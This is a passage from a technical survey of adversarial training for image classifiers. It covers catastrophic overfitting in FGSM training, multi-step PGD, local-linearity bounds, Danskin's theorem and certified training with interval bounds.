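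Pan argues that training doesn't undo the collapse because the training loss barely changes when it happens. Along straight lines from a running average of the weights to the current weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, even on lines where robustness fell by about 70%. However, the running average is not the same as the weights that training had just left. The doubling of FGSM accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run suggests that the training loss can also fall during a collapse. In both cases, minimizing the loss doesn't push the weights back.

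### Attempts to repair the single step

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball before training on it. This removed the variety but barely changed robust accuracy (50.6% compared with 50.5%). They concluded that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter, so that the linear approximation is more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut to $7/255$ did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% and 45.6%, with training stopped before any collapse in both cases).

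Random starts also prevent collapse only at smaller radii. In the experiments that introduced GradAlign, a penalty on low gradient alignment, robust accuracy with random starts was zero again at radius $10/255$. GradAlign prevented collapse at radii up to $32/255$ but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, matched GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to twice the radius to the image, takes the gradient step from there, and doesn't clip the result. Its perturbations are longer on average than those of Wong and colleagues, so shorter perturbations can't fully explain why noise helps.

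N-FGSM can also fail at larger radii. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024), N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38% at radius $8/255$ to 7% at $16/255$ and 0.2% at $24/255$.

Newer fixes monitor training or change the attack's norm. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with no collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm when the gradient concentrates in a few pixels. A version with added noise and a consistency term reached 49.6%.

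### Whether multi-step training collapses too

Catastrophic overfitting can also occur with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to whichever weak attack training uses, and reproduces it with a single step of DeepFool. More attack steps make it rarer. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) found that two PGD steps were enough to prevent it. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), training with seven steps at $8/255$ stayed stable for 200 epochs, while FGSM training collapsed.

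Two-step training becomes unreliable at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it collapse, and *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that it sometimes gave poor robustness at $16/255$. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in single-step training but does not limit it to that case. In experiments by De Palma and colleagues, neither five-step nor ten-step training collapsed at radii up to $24/255$. But five-step training gave lower accuracy under AutoAttack than ten-step training, by a relative 7% at $8/255$ and 24% at $24/255$. Training therefore seems to need more steps as the radius grows.

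Multi-step training does suffer from robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robust accuracy on test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the sudden collapse. In Cevher's figures for a classifier trained with ten-step PGD, accuracy under the same attack fell from a best of 46.7% to 39.9% by the end of training. Because this loss appears on test images under the training attack, it is mainly a failure to generalize, not a failure of the attack.

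### Local linearity

Training with a longer attack tends to make the loss more nearly linear. A bend in the loss lowers the training loss only if the attack misses the peak behind it, and a longer attack misses fewer peaks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest deviation of the loss from its linear approximation anywhere in the threat set:

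$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\delta \in S} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla L(x)\big|.$$

On CIFAR-10 at radius $8/255$, $\gamma$ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

A short calculation shows what this means for an attack. Let $\delta_F$ be the FGSM perturbation, which maximizes the linear term. For every allowed $\delta$,

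$$L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla L(x) + \gamma \;\le\; L(x) + \delta_F\cdot\nabla L(x) + \gamma \;\le\; L(x+\delta_F) + 2\gamma.$$

A single step therefore falls at most $2\gamma$ short of the maximum loss. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.2, so an image with an FGSM loss below 0.49 has a worst-case loss below 0.69 and therefore no adversarial example. If $\gamma$ is 10, the bound of 20 is useless. If the inequality holds at all weights and the outer minimization succeeds, averaging it over the data also limits how far the worst-case loss after training with this attack can be from the best possible.

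But $\gamma$ is itself a maximum over the threat set, and computing it exactly can be as hard as the attack. In the cut network, for example, the computed gradient at the centre is zero, so $\gamma$ for the network's output equals the maximum the attacker is looking for. Qin and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ with 50 steps of PGD, so the true value may be higher. Gradient alignment is easier to compute but gives no bound, because it samples only random points and ignores the gradient's length.

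De Palma and colleagues used interval arithmetic to calculate an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so their evidence doesn't depend on an attack succeeding. The bound was lower for networks trained with more PGD steps. It also fell as the training radius grew for networks trained with five or ten steps, but rose for those trained with N-FGSM. The bound was still too loose to certify any image for the PGD-trained networks, so it supports the trend but doesn't show that PGD is nearly exact on them.

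Training can also encourage linearity directly. Qin and colleagues did this by penalizing an estimate of $\gamma$, which made training on ImageNet five times faster than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they compared the two methods using the same architecture and a smooth version of the ReLU. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network had 57.9% accuracy and the penalized network had 56.4%. Under a much stronger attack that targeted every class in turn, the penalized network did better, with 52.8% accuracy against 49.8%. Multi-step adversarial training may therefore still favour networks on which attacks like the one used in training do badly, though the effect is far smaller than in catastrophic overfitting.

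Even after multi-step adversarial training, PGD can still fall short of the worst case. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples that PGD had missed on PGD-trained networks. Reaching a loss 0.2 below the maximum is enough to make PGD miss an example that is misclassified by only a small margin.

### Danskin's theorem

Even an exact attack leaves a question about the outer minimization. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, yet training treats it as fixed when it computes the weight update. A theorem that Danskin published in 1966 justifies this. Let

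$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If $S$ is closed and bounded and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ exists and varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$, then the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the weights move in direction $d$ is

$$D_d\,\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} d \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

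If there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, then the worst-case loss $\phi$ has gradient $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$, so training on $\delta^*$ as if it were fixed gives the correct gradient. ReLU networks don't fully meet the conditions for this result, because their gradient jumps where a ReLU switches on or off.

The theorem gives no guarantee if the attack doesn't find the maximum. In the one-ReLU example with $s = 4$ and $c = 12$, FGSM returns $\delta = 1$, where raising $c$ lowers the loss. But the worst perturbation is $\delta = 1/2$, where the loss doesn't depend on $c$.

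Mądry and colleagues also stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that when several perturbations attain the maximum, any nonzero gradient at one of them gives a direction that lowers $\phi$. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Cevher's lecture illustrates the error with $\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]} \delta\theta = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximizer, and the gradient at $\delta = 1$ is 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises $|\theta|$.

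In that case $\theta = 0$ is already the best choice, so no step could have helped. With a second weight, the same error can block real progress. Take weights $a$ and $b$ and the loss $a + 2b\delta$, so that the worst loss is $a + 2|b|$. At $b = 0$ the perturbations $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ are both maximizers, with gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, a step of size $\eta$ lowers $a$ by $\eta$ and $b$ by $2\eta$. The worst loss then changes by

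$$-\eta + 2 \cdot 2\eta = 3\eta,$$

so it rises, whatever the step size. Lowering $a$ alone would have reduced it.

A large enough step can raise the worst loss even without an exact tie. At $b = 0.01$ the worst perturbation is unique and the gradient is correct, but a step larger than about 0.013 still raises the worst loss, because $\delta = -1$ replaces $\delta = 1$ as the worst perturbation partway through the step. Near-ties are common in practice. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

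Latorre and colleagues proposed finding several maximizers and using them to build a direction that lowers the loss at all of them. In the two-weight example, averaging the two gradients gives $(1, 0)$, which leads to the right step. Their method did not replace PGD training, which they report still performs better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations). The theory doesn't cover these networks. Cevher notes that the missing guarantee doesn't seem to matter in practice.

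### Training on upper bounds

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of relying on an attack, so the network can't learn to fool a weak one. But a loose bound can make the network lose more accuracy than robustness requires.

De Palma and colleagues compared this approach with adversarial training on a seven-layer network. The first four rows give accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last gives the share of test images that interval arithmetic certified for the network trained on interval bounds.

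| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| Interval bounds | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Certified, interval bounds | 29.0% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 3.7% |

Training on the bound did about 11 percentage points worse than training with ten-step PGD at $8/255$. At the two larger radii on CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than PGD, but it did worse on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

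The last two rows also show that AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most about 0.4 percentage points on the networks trained with interval bounds. Certified training had made these networks easy both to certify and to attack nearly exactly. It doesn't always have this effect. On the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues trained with a different certified bound at radius 0.4, PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images.

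The method also depends on the architecture. On a deeper residual network, the interval bound before training was more than $10^{10}$ times larger than on the seven-layer network, and training on it alone was not feasible. De Palma and colleagues instead multiplied powers of the two losses,

$$L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha} \cdot L_{\text{interval}}^{\,\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the upper bound. With a suitable $\alpha$, this prevented catastrophic overfitting even when a single FGSM step supplied the attack loss.

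### A convex program for one hidden layer

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) restricts the weights of networks with one hidden layer so that the worst perturbation of every training input is given by a formula. The method builds on Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation of ordinary training. Each hidden unit is on for some of the $n$ training inputs and off for the others. If this pattern is fixed in advance, the unit's output on the training data is linear in its weights, and minimizing a convex loss becomes a convex problem.

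An attacker could switch a unit by perturbing an input, so Bai and colleagues require the pattern to hold over the whole threat set. For a unit with weight vector $v$ and a training input $x_k$, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can change $v \cdot x_k$ by at most $\varepsilon\|v\|_1$. The requirement is therefore

$$v \cdot x_k \ge \varepsilon\|v\|_1 \;\text{ if the unit is on at } x_k, \qquad v \cdot x_k \le -\varepsilon\|v\|_1 \;\text{ if it is off.}$$

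For example, if $v = (3, -1)$ and $x_k = (1, 0.5)$, then $v \cdot x_k = 2.5$ and $\|v\|_1 = 4$, so the unit stays on for any radius up to $2.5/4 = 0.625$. Xiao and colleagues used a penalty to encourage this kind of stability, but here it is a hard constraint.

The network is then affine over the threat set around each training input, and the attacker's problem has the simple solution that affine networks always have. Let $u_k$ be the sum of the weight vectors of all units that are on at $x_k$, with their output weights included, and let the label $y_k$ be $1$ or $-1$. For the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct answer wins by at least 1, the worst loss at $x_k$ is exactly

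$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k\, u_k\cdot x_k + \varepsilon\|u_k\|_1\big).$$

This expression is convex in the weights, so standard algorithms can solve the whole min-max problem to global optimality.

The difficulty now comes from the number of patterns. Without perturbations, 40 training points in the plane allow at most about 11,000 patterns, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. With perturbations, it can reach $2^n$ for $n$ training points. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. In an experiment with ordinary training on 40 points, 128 sampled patterns gave about as low a loss as 2,048. Sampling can miss better networks, but the formula for the worst loss stays exact because every unit still satisfies the constraint.

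The constraint also excludes networks whose units switch inside a threat set, so the program's optimum is only an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss an unrestricted network could achieve. The hyperplane where a unit switches must stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from every training input in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which gets harder with each additional input. The constraint applies only to the training data, so units can still switch within the threat set around a new input, where the formula no longer holds.
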